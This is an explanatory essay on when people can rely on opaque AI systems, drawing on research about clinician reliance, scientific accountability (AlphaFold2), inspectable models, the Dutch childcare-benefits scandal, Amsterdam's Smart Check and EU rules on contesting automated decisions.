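Real cases will rarely be this perverse. The theorem shows that even knowing how accurate and well calibrated each judge is can't guarantee that a way of combining their judgements will work, not that combining them usually fails. A guarantee requires data on how the judges behave together. Peng and colleagues allow one safe exception, where a judge who is calibrated and completely certain overrides the other. A hospital, for example, could follow the system by default and let doctors correct only obvious mistakes. Lange's fourth condition is much looser, since it applies whenever the system plausibly missed something.

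There is some evidence that professionals double count. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions, and compared their answers with the averaged opinion of five specialists. The program scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, on the same ranking measure that gave Clairity's program 0.70. A statistical combination of the program's prediction and the radiologist's own scored 0.88. But seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their answers best fitted a model in which they gave the program too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although the researchers had told them that it came from the same X-ray.

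The experiment also supports Lange on one point, that the radiologists had evidence worth adding. When they received the patient's clinical history, which the program never used, their average distance from the specialists' verdict fell by 4%.

### What would decide between the two views

A clinic can use its own cases to test whether a doctor should weigh the output against her own judgment or defer to it. It would record the doctor's estimate before she sees the output, the output, her final estimate and what happened to the patient. If her final estimates are more accurate than the output alone, she should keep weighing it. If they are less accurate, the clinic should check whether a statistical formula that combines her first estimate with the output is more accurate than the output alone. If it isn't, she has nothing useful to add in cases of this kind and should defer.

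If the formula does beat the output, her evidence is valuable but she is combining it badly with the output, which is roughly what Agarwal and colleagues found. Telling her to ignore her evidence would then waste it. The clinic might do better to let the formula combine the two, though Agarwal and colleagues caution that people may change what they report once they know a machine will process it. Training might also help, but telling people how accurate the AI is may not be enough. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to guess from photographs whether someone was over 21. AI recommendations shifted their beliefs in the same broad pattern whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was.

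A short trial can't test Lange's claim that weighing recommendations preserves expertise. Researchers would have to test doctors without the system after years of using it, and compare those who had deferred to it with those who had kept weighing its recommendations. Lange leaves open whether careful deference to a chatbot lasts, since people who talk to one for long enough tend to start treating it as a person.

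## The case for requiring someone who understands the system and answers for it

A chatbot can't take responsibility for its advice, however carefully a user weighs it. Some writers conclude that a person must take responsibility, and that nobody can do so for a system nobody understands. Others want the system to be simple enough to inspect. People often make these two demands together, but one can be met without the other. A company can promise to compensate anyone its opaque program harms, and a formula in an old journal may be clear even though its author is dead and nobody maintains it.

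### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen makes the case for an accountable person in science. She starts with collaborations like that of Hardwig's 99 physicists, where no member can check the whole result. Members have to assume that their colleagues did not invent data, cut corners or steal ideas. They also depend on one another's value judgements. Suppose a member of a drug-safety team is counting damaged cells under a microscope and some are borderline. The team may abandon a useful drug if she counts them as damaged, or miss a harmful one if she doesn't. Her colleagues trust her to strike a balance they could accept.

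Scientists limit this trust by training newcomers, documenting their work and reviewing each other's papers. But these checks also depend on trust, because people have to document and review honestly. Using instruments requires trust too. On Koskinen's account, a biologist who can't explain her microscope may still use it because she can trust the people who designed it, who do understand it.

Some AI systems have no one who understands them and can answer for them. The engineers who trained an image classifier to count cells chose its data and general design, but none of them decided how it would treat a borderline cell, and perhaps none of them knows. Scientists who use its counts are relying on judgements that no one can answer for.

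Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why it is acceptable for scientists to rely on opaque AI. She calls such AI highly useful and doesn't conclude that scientists should give it up. She is concerned about outputs that are themselves used as evidence, not about ideas that a scientist gets from an opaque system and then tests by other means. Someone who accepts her premises and wants a rule for practice could say that scientists should not treat an opaque system's outputs as evidence until a person can answer for them.

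Koskinen considers three ways of avoiding the problem. One is to say that reliability is enough, as Durán and Formanek do. She grants that they describe current practice well, but they don't discuss who is responsible for a program, and a good test result doesn't make anyone responsible for the value judgements in the program.

Another option is to treat the program like a colleague. Scientists already depend on it as they once depended only on people, but it cannot take responsibility, which is what made depending on people acceptable. The philosopher Ronald Giere described the Hubble Space Telescope as a system of people and machines in which only the people are agents. Koskinen thinks this description works for the telescope because understanding the equipment is always somebody's job.

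The last option is to treat the scientist and the program as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers allow this if the scientist can tell when something has gone wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler error that mattered just as much. The philosopher Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen responds that scientists don't take memory on trust, and historians don't accept recollections without question. Scientists have to offer a justification that others can examine, however they arrived at a claim, and for an opaque program's output there may be none.

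### The AlphaFold2 counterexample

Ortmann replies with a counterexample in *Of opaque oracles*. AlphaFold2, a deep-learning program from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories can measure the shape instead, but this can take months or years. Biologists routinely use the program's predictions, although nobody can fully explain how it arrives at them.

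They have good evidence for doing so. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. The organisers pick proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Independent assessors then score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids lie close to their measured positions. A prediction that scores above 90 is about as accurate as an experiment. Earlier programs rarely reached 90, but AlphaFold2 did so for most of the proteins. DeepMind couldn't have fitted the program to the measured shapes, because it had no access to them.

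AlphaFold2 also reports confidence in two ways. Each amino acid gets a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around it would match an experiment. A separate figure estimates how far one part of the protein may be out of place relative to another. If a biologist saw high scores for two compact sections but a large estimated error in their relative position, she could use the shape of each section and ignore their arrangement.

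Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust in somebody who understands it. On this view, researchers must have shown by compelling tests that the system is reliable in the context in question, and the people who ran those tests must have been trustworthy. This challenges Koskinen's premise that someone must understand an instrument before others may depend on it, but not her premise that science needs trust between accountable people, because biologists still have to trust the CASP assessors.

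The reply works only for contexts that someone has tested. In *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*, Agarwal and McShan point to potential weaknesses with proteins that are not rigid and compact. AlphaFold's confidence scores can also mislead. In one protein, two amino acids scored 93.9 and 90.5 although AlphaFold had misplaced their side chains. Such errors matter to a chemist who wants to know how a drug would fit, and a researcher quoted in New Mexico Consortium's *Researchers Assess AlphaFold Model Accuracy* sees no substitute for experimental data for that purpose. The assessment team recommends treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming them by experiment.

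Scientists often use AI predictions without confirming them first. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that most AlphaFold predictions have never been tested experimentally, and that researchers take them at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. Trust in the untested predictions therefore depends entirely on how well the tested proteins represent the rest.

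Protein scientists are also unusually well placed to test an opaque system. Song (2026) traces AlphaFold's reliability to its ties with other scientific work and with scientific communities. Biologists had a large stock of measured protein shapes and an established blind contest before DeepMind entered the field. A hospital has much less with which to test a program that predicts cancer five years ahead. AlphaFold is therefore a counterexample to the claim that someone must always understand the system, but it doesn't show that every opaque system has testers who can answer for it.

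### Whether responsibility requires understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen sets the standard of responsibility too high. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding everything inside it that affects its output, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Peters argues that Koskinen needs the first meaning, and that nobody meets that standard. Koskinen accepts that researchers are not aware of every assumption behind their own conclusions. If responsibility required full understanding, scientists couldn't take responsibility even for their own work.

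He also gives the example of parents, who are usually liable when their three-year-old damages someone's property, even though they don't fully understand why the child did it. This example is weaker, because parents who pay for the damage aren't vouching for anything the child says. Scientists who use a result need someone to vouch for it, and an offer to compensate them if it's wrong doesn't meet that need.

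The comparison with researchers' own minds is more persuasive, but Koskinen has a partial answer to it. A mathematician may have no idea why a strategy occurred to her, yet her colleagues can check the proof. Peters responds that the reasons scientists give are often rationalisations after the fact, and that software can supply similar rationalisations for an opaque model. But a proof supports the theorem however the mathematician came up with it. An account of which pixels influenced a classifier describes the classifier, and gives no reason to think that a cell is damaged unless it leads to evidence about the cell. Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask, but scientists can still offer support for their conclusions that others can check, which many opaque models can't.

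He also warns that if no one can be responsible for a system that no one fully understands, the companies that build opaque systems escape responsibility for products they chose to design and sell. He proposes that developers and scientists record the design choices, the performance measures and the reasons for thinking a system suits its task, and that independent auditors check the outcome.

### What understanding adds to a good test record

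Even on this weaker standard, someone has to keep the system reliable. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) explains why that may be harder than with older instruments. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that test accuracy alone justifies them or that their justification for relying on instruments or human experts also applies to deep learning.

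Radiation passing through the gas in a Geiger counter sets off an electrical charge, so the counter works whether or not its user knows why. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified. Once tests have established the conditions in which such an instrument works, a physical process keeps it working in those conditions.

Scientists have a reason to trust a computer simulation that they lack for a deep-learning model, because they know the simulation's equations and therefore where they apply. Engineers don't know what general rules, if any, a deep-learning model's arithmetic implements, or where those rules would fail. Even if the model has reasons, no one can examine them as mathematicians examine a colleague's proof.

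That leaves the test record, but Duede points out that training can produce many models that score equally well in tests and then behave differently in use. In an invented example, models A and B each classify 950 of 1,000 skin photographs correctly. Model A has learned from the skin, while model B has learned partly from the rulers that staff lay beside suspicious moles. At a second clinic, where nobody uses rulers, A gets 940 of 1,000 right and B gets 700. The original test record did not show this difference. Photographs from both clinics would have exposed it, but the testers would have had to think of including a clinic without rulers. Rare cases cause a similar difficulty, because some fields have so many kinds of them that a test set can include only a few.

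Duede's argument supports Koskinen's claim that opaque AI is not just another instrument. But his telescope example undermines her account of why older instruments were acceptable, since astronomers relied on lenses that nobody could explain. They knew where the lenses were reliable because they had tested them repeatedly and the physical process was stable. AlphaFold2 has also been tested repeatedly, but it has no such physical process. It is therefore reasonable to require someone who knows the conditions in which a system works, keeps its use within them and answers for the result. Understanding how the system works would make this much easier, because testers who lack that understanding have to guess which conditions to try.

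### Models simple enough to inspect

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models people can follow from the start, instead of adding explanations afterwards that may not match the model. One of her example models predicts another arrest for male defendants aged 18 to 20, defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and any defendant with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret.

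Inspection can reveal faults that testing misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. A doctor who could read the rule would see at once that something was wrong with it, even though a test on past cases would have counted it as a success.

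Rudin, whom Peters quotes, rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth that they must be. Her claim is limited to data made up of meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a defendant's number of arrests. With such data, she found that complex models often do no better than simple ones. She reasons in part that when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Duede sees a danger in having so many models, because one like B can go unnoticed when its score equals the others'. Using simple models, as Rudin recommends, addresses this problem, since someone who can read both models can see which one uses the rulers.

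Later studies mostly support her view where her condition holds. Peters cites Janela and Bajorath (2022), who predicted how strongly chemical compounds would act on their targets. Looking up the most similar known compounds worked about as well as using complex models.

Inspectable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In 2024 Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues published AsymMirai, which estimates breast-cancer risk from differences between a woman's left and right breasts and shows the radiologist where they are. It was nearly as accurate as the opaque model it was based on, but it still used a deep network to extract the features it compared. No inspectable model predicts protein shapes nearly as well as AlphaFold2.

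So a court or a bank that uses tables of facts about people should have to show that an opaque model does better than an inspectable one before buying it. A screening programme faces a harder choice. If the inspectable model finds 11 of the 20 cancers among 1,000 women and the opaque one finds 12, with the same number of false alarms, choosing the inspectable model means missing one more cancer. That might be justified if inspection prevents failures at other clinics, but the programme would need evidence that it does.

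### Doctors who answer for advice they cannot explain

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm that occurs. The guidance isn't binding, but the federation represents the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States, 71 in all according to JD Supra. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* takes a similar position.

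Under the 2024 policy, doctors need a rationale whether they follow a recommendation or reject it. A doctor who follows one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. FSMB thinks opaque systems may greatly benefit patients and doesn't want to ban them. It accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain an output step by step, but it expects her to offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output" and to say why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care.

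The radiologist whose patient has a 6% risk score can do the latter. She can cite the program's study, the guideline threshold, the FDA's caution about scores above 5% and whatever else she knows about the woman. But she can say little about how the program arrived at 6%, except that something in the images was associated with later cancer in past patients. If she names a particular patch of tissue, she is guessing. A board that insists on an interpretation may therefore get plausible guesses. It would learn more by asking how the program performs on patients like this one, and whether the radiologist had reason to think this case was an exception.

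Koskinen wants one person to both understand the system and answer for it, but under the policy the doctor answers for the system while its developer knows more about it. Medical boards have limited power to change this, because they regulate doctors, not tools. FSMB does recommend that hospitals give doctors performance reports and review their AI tools regularly, and that developers design tools that boards can audit. Without these measures, a doctor may be responsible for a fault that only the developer or the hospital could have found.

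A doctor may be able to check more when the system is a language model, but the checking takes work. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides it into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate. Ashoo observes that a doctor who completes all three steps may have done most of the work the system was supposed to save.

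The policy appears to be unchanged, since FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium* still listed it in September 2026. But in May of that year, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup that will assess it as part of a wider review, with particular attention to AI that performs clinical tasks with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The American Medical Association also voted in 2026 to oppose autonomous systems as substitutes for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The 2024 policy assumes that a doctor chose to use the system and can be disciplined for it. If a company's software renews a prescription with no doctor involved, the boards may have no one to discipline.

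## The case for decisions that the people affected can contest

A patient who distrusts her doctor's software can usually refuse the treatment or find another doctor. She has no such choice when the state stops her benefits or a judge sends her to jail. Many political philosophers think that officials with this kind of power over her therefore owe her reasons she can understand and dispute. If a tax office always fined the right people but couldn't tell them why, they would have to take its accuracy on faith.

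### Danaher's argument

The philosopher John Danaher gives the best-known version of this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people involved can do. He worries that nobody can follow how such a system reaches its results. He sets aside the privacy concern that governments gather data secretly.

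He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If good results make government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a government must justify its procedures in terms that the people subject to them can understand. Danaher puts software in the place of the experts:

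1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces both participation and comprehension.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can find an item only by following the route the program gives them. He thinks a government may not treat citizens this way. Someone who is told that a program picks out likely tax evaders must also be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code.

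Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Danaher supports it with a mixed view, in which legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that predictably ended in disaster would be legitimate if only procedure mattered.

The mixed view also limits Danaher's conclusion, because good results can outweigh some loss of comprehension. He accepts that software may find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated selection could protect minorities from biased officials, although programmers can build in their own biases. He therefore doubts that governments should dismantle these systems. He considers remedies from human review to merging people with machines,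 but finds none that would clearly be enough by itself.

### Officials are opaque too

A common reply is that human officials are opaque too, as Schliesser observed of people in general. Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold software to a standard people don't meet. A benefits officer may not know why she finds an applicant's story unconvincing. Danaher's argument applies to her too, since he took it from an argument against human experts.

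A court can check whether an officer's grounds for a decision are true and whether the law permits them, however the officer arrived at them, just as mathematicians can check a colleague's proof. If the officer writes that an applicant hid a savings account, the applicant can show that the account belongs to her sister. An applicant who is told only that her risk score is 83% has no stated grounds to refute.

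An office can also use an opaque program without basing decisions on its score. The program might choose which files to examine, while an officer still has to prove that the account exists and belongs to the applicant. Opacity then does less harm, but still some. Investigations burden honest people, and if the program sends investigators mostly to one group, that group's mistakes will be found more often than everyone else's.

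*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) points out an advantage that software has over officials. An auditor can run a program again with one fact changed, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with an official. However, the auditor needs access to the program, and a person disputing a decision rarely has it.

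Appeals also correct mistakes, so part of the case for contestability is about accuracy. In a hypothetical benefits office, staff wrongly refuse 500 of 10,000 applicants. They give reasons, and appeals correct 40% of the errors, leaving 300. An opaque program wrongly refuses 250, but most of those people can't tell what to dispute, so appeals correct 20 of the errors, leaving 230. If the office could give usable reasons for the program's decisions and appeals again corrected 40%, 150 would remain. So even people who care only about results should want reasons when they can get them.

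The two sides disagree about cases where the AI cannot give usable reasons, and the choice is between 300 wrongful refusals with reasons and 230 without. Anyone who puts contestability first must choose the 300, and it is hard to see how they would justify this to the 70 extra people wrongly refused. Danaher's mixed view allows either choice. Putting contestability first is more plausible when the state wants to imprison someone than when it is allocating limited places on a training course.

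### What the system predicts

A person may also object to what a score measures. Developers need a target outcome that appears in past records, and it often differs from what officials care about. A judge setting bail wants to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) documented the effect of such a choice in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for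 extra care from about 18% to 47%. The program predicted costs well for both groups, so a test of how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the bias.

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan generalise the point in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which examines systems that base decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of what will happen to them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential examples, and found that the same objections applied to all eight. One objection is the gap between the target and the real goal. Another is that a good prediction may not indicate a good decision. A program may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his court date without showing whether to jail him or text him a reminder. They also argue that giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes staff time, which reduces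 the savings that made automation attractive.

They conclude that redesign can't easily remove these problems and that developers should have to show why such systems are legitimate at all. That may be too pessimistic about targets. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a target combining costs with measures of health reduced the bias by 84%. Human officials also use poor stand-ins for what they care about, usually without writing them down. An algorithm's target is at least explicit, so people can argue about it if they know what it is.

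The best time for that argument is before anyone builds the system. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) borrow validity from social science, where researchers ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They turn it into questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. If an agency published its answers, citizens could object to the choice of what to predict without understanding how the model works.

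### Recommending policies

Officials can also ask an AI system for policy advice, such as whether to limit rents. Such advice rarely has a track record. A program that scores benefit applications makes thousands of predictions, and investigators can check many of them, but a city that limits rents never finds out what would have happened without the limit. Economists can compare it with similar cities, and governments can run randomised trials of small measures, such as the wording of a reminder letter. But most large policies happen once, and experts may still dispute their effects decades later.

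People also disagree about the goal. Suppose a city can choose between two ways of checking benefit claims. The first recovers €2 million a year and investigates 900 honest people. The second recovers €1.5 million and investigates 300 honest people. The first therefore recovers €500,000 more but investigates 600 more honest people, which is about €833 for each additional person. Someone who thinks that sparing an honest person an investigation is worth more than €833 should prefer the second. Recommending either policy involves a judgment about how much that is worth, and even perfect forecasts wouldn't show that the judgment was right.

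Officials were already using general-purpose language models for such work in 2025. In August, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In July, the *Washington Post* described an AI tool that the US Department of Government Efficiency had built to identify federal regulations for repeal. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the *Post* that the tool had made several errors, including treating correct legal language as a mistake.

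The British government has evaluated a more limited tool called Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations into themes. Officials first used it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures that drew more than 2,000 responses. The government reported in May 2025 that Consult's results were nearly identical to those of human readers. This is useful evidence about sorting responses, a task where people can check the answer, but not about whether a model can recommend good rules for cosmetic procedures.

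Readers can also check the facts in a policy report. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a review of automated welfare penalties. The review contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed the use of a language model. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the recommendations. This may be true, but nobody can test it against a record of past recommendations.

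Policy advice is in one respect easier to contest than a risk score, because it usually comes with arguments. People can judge an argument for limiting rents on its merits, whoever or whatever produced it, and a minister who adopts it can publish it and defend it in parliament. It then matters less that no one can inspect the model, although the advice may still leave out an option or a group of people that the minister didn't think to ask about.

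### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the standard example of an opaque system used against people who couldn't challenge it. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). From 2013 the tax administration used a model to estimate the risk that an application for childcare benefit was incorrect or fraudulent. The model learned from past cases, and one of its factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

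A human was therefore involved in the process, but had little basis for disagreeing with the model. An official who knows only that a family is high-risk will probably look for something wrong, and the benefit scheme was so complicated that there often was something, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. The tax administration then often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, not just the part in dispute, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Many parents never learned what they were supposed to have done wrong.

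The software caused only part of this. Officials applied the all-or-nothing rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

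The parents had a right of appeal throughout, but it did them little good because they didn't know what to rebut and the courts accepted a harsh rule. A better explanation of the score could have exposed the use of nationality much sooner. It would not have helped a mother who really had missed a €200 payment and owed €15,000 as a result, because she needed the rule itself to be changed.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

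Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its welfare department developed Smart Check, which helped staff decide whether to investigate an application for welfare benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register. The program didn't refuse anyone benefits. The entry lists a data-protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and an ethics guide.

Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. According to their account, which the Pulitzer Center published, the city followed emerging best practice and invested much time and money in the program. It then tried the program on live applications and found that it was neither fair nor effective enough. The city had stopped using it by September 2023, and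 the journalists reported the story in 2025.

The model was designed to be readable. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's commentary published by The Digital Speaker, describes it as an "explainable boosting machine" that used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive characteristic. Models of this type add up a separate contribution from each criterion (and sometimes from pairs of criteria), so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. The pneumonia model in which doctors could spot the dangerous rule about asthma belongs to the same family.

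Even so, early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. In response, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more. According to the same commentary, the model instead unfairly singled out Dutch nationals and women in the pilot. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, in its summary of the investigation, also reports that bias against women remained in the pilot and led the city to scrap the system.

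Bias against women can go unnoticed even in a model whose formula people can read. Suppose the model adds points for every recent change of address, and honest women who apply happen to move more often than honest men. The formula doesn't mention women, and the rule looks reasonable. Doctors know enough about asthma to spot a bad rule about it, but a welfare officer has no comparable knowledge about addresses. The city would find the problem only by counting how many honest men and how many honest women the model flagged.

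So transparency didn't make Smart Check fair, and there is no reason to think it could have made the 15 criteria better at predicting which applications deserved investigation. But transparency does help people find out that a system should be dropped, provided that somebody tests its results and has the power to withdraw it. The city measured the errors, stopped the pilot and released the material that let outsiders check its account. The Dutch tax administration, by contrast, used its model for years before the public learned how it worked.

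Giving people a right to appeal may not win their consent either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions, and that they remained fundamentally opposed to it. Appeals can still be useful, since a person who distrusts a system can win her case. People who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses, which suggests that officials who have never claimed benefits are poor judges of what claimants will accept.

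### What EU law requires

European Union law gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. If such a decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

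The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency gave her indicated a very good credit standing. It told her only that the score gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

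The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A company must explain its system however complex it is. Providing the algorithm or a detailed account of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A country may not rule that trade secrets always come first.

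A company can often produce an explanation of this kind for an opaque model by changing one input at a time and running the model again. CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years. She could then reply that she has lived there for three, or that her address shouldn't count. But she still wouldn't know why the model gives addresses so much weight, and she couldn't challenge the choice of target. Whether explanations help people tell good outputs from bad ones is a separate, experimental question.

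The right is also slow to use. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court over how to enforce it.

The GDPR's protection against automated decisions covers only those "based solely" on automated processing, so it might not cover a decision that a person merely signs. The court closed part of this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. A decision is probably outside the rule if an official properly investigates the flagged file and reaches her own conclusion.

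The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations too readily. The Dutch officials who saw a high score without a reason could hardly have met this standard. Article 86 gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, it also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

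These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed many of them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. In October 2026 the position is as follows:

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR rights to an explanation and to contest automated decisions | Now |
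| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14: oversight of systems for listed uses, such as public benefits and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The status of Article 86 is uncertain. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. But according to the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right depends on a decision involving a high-risk system from the Act's list of uses, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A benefits office could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that the list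 already exists and that lawmakers did not postpone Article 86.

It is also debatable whether the list covers a program like Smart Check. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and a city might argue that choosing whom to investigate is a different task. The city couldn't rely on an officer making the final decision, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). The Commission expects to finish these guidelines by the end of 2026.

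Systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply get a further grace period, generally until someone significantly changes their design. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. These rules mostly don't cover policy advice, because Article 86 applies to decisions about particular people and the Act's list doesn't include asking a chatbot whether to limit rents.

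## How much better medical decisions become with AI

Medicine is a good field for checking how much AI improves real decisions, because researchers have run randomised trials, which randomly assign who gets the AI. But the trials measure different things, and some of the most impressive results for AI come from the tests least directly related to patients' health.

The weakest evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that doctors work through while experts grade their answers. They are weak because whoever wrote the case has already asked the patient the right questions and chosen which test results to include. Ratings of real consultations are more informative, though raters often see only what the doctor wrote down. Counts of what doctors find, such as tumours, are better still, but finding a tumour helps a patient only if it leads to treatment the patient needed. The best evidence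 is whether patients end up healthier. For all of these measures, a randomised comparison is more reliable than comparing clinics before and after they adopt an AI program, because other things change over the same period.

### Doctors with written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of diagnostic vignettes. All the doctors could use their normal reference works, and a randomly chosen group could also use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −4 to 8. Access to the model may therefore have helped a little or done slight harm.

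*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Doctors who copied its answers on these cases would therefore have scored higher than those who used it as an aid.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested how 92 doctors made treatment decisions in five vignettes with no single right answer. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who could not, and took about two minutes longer per case.

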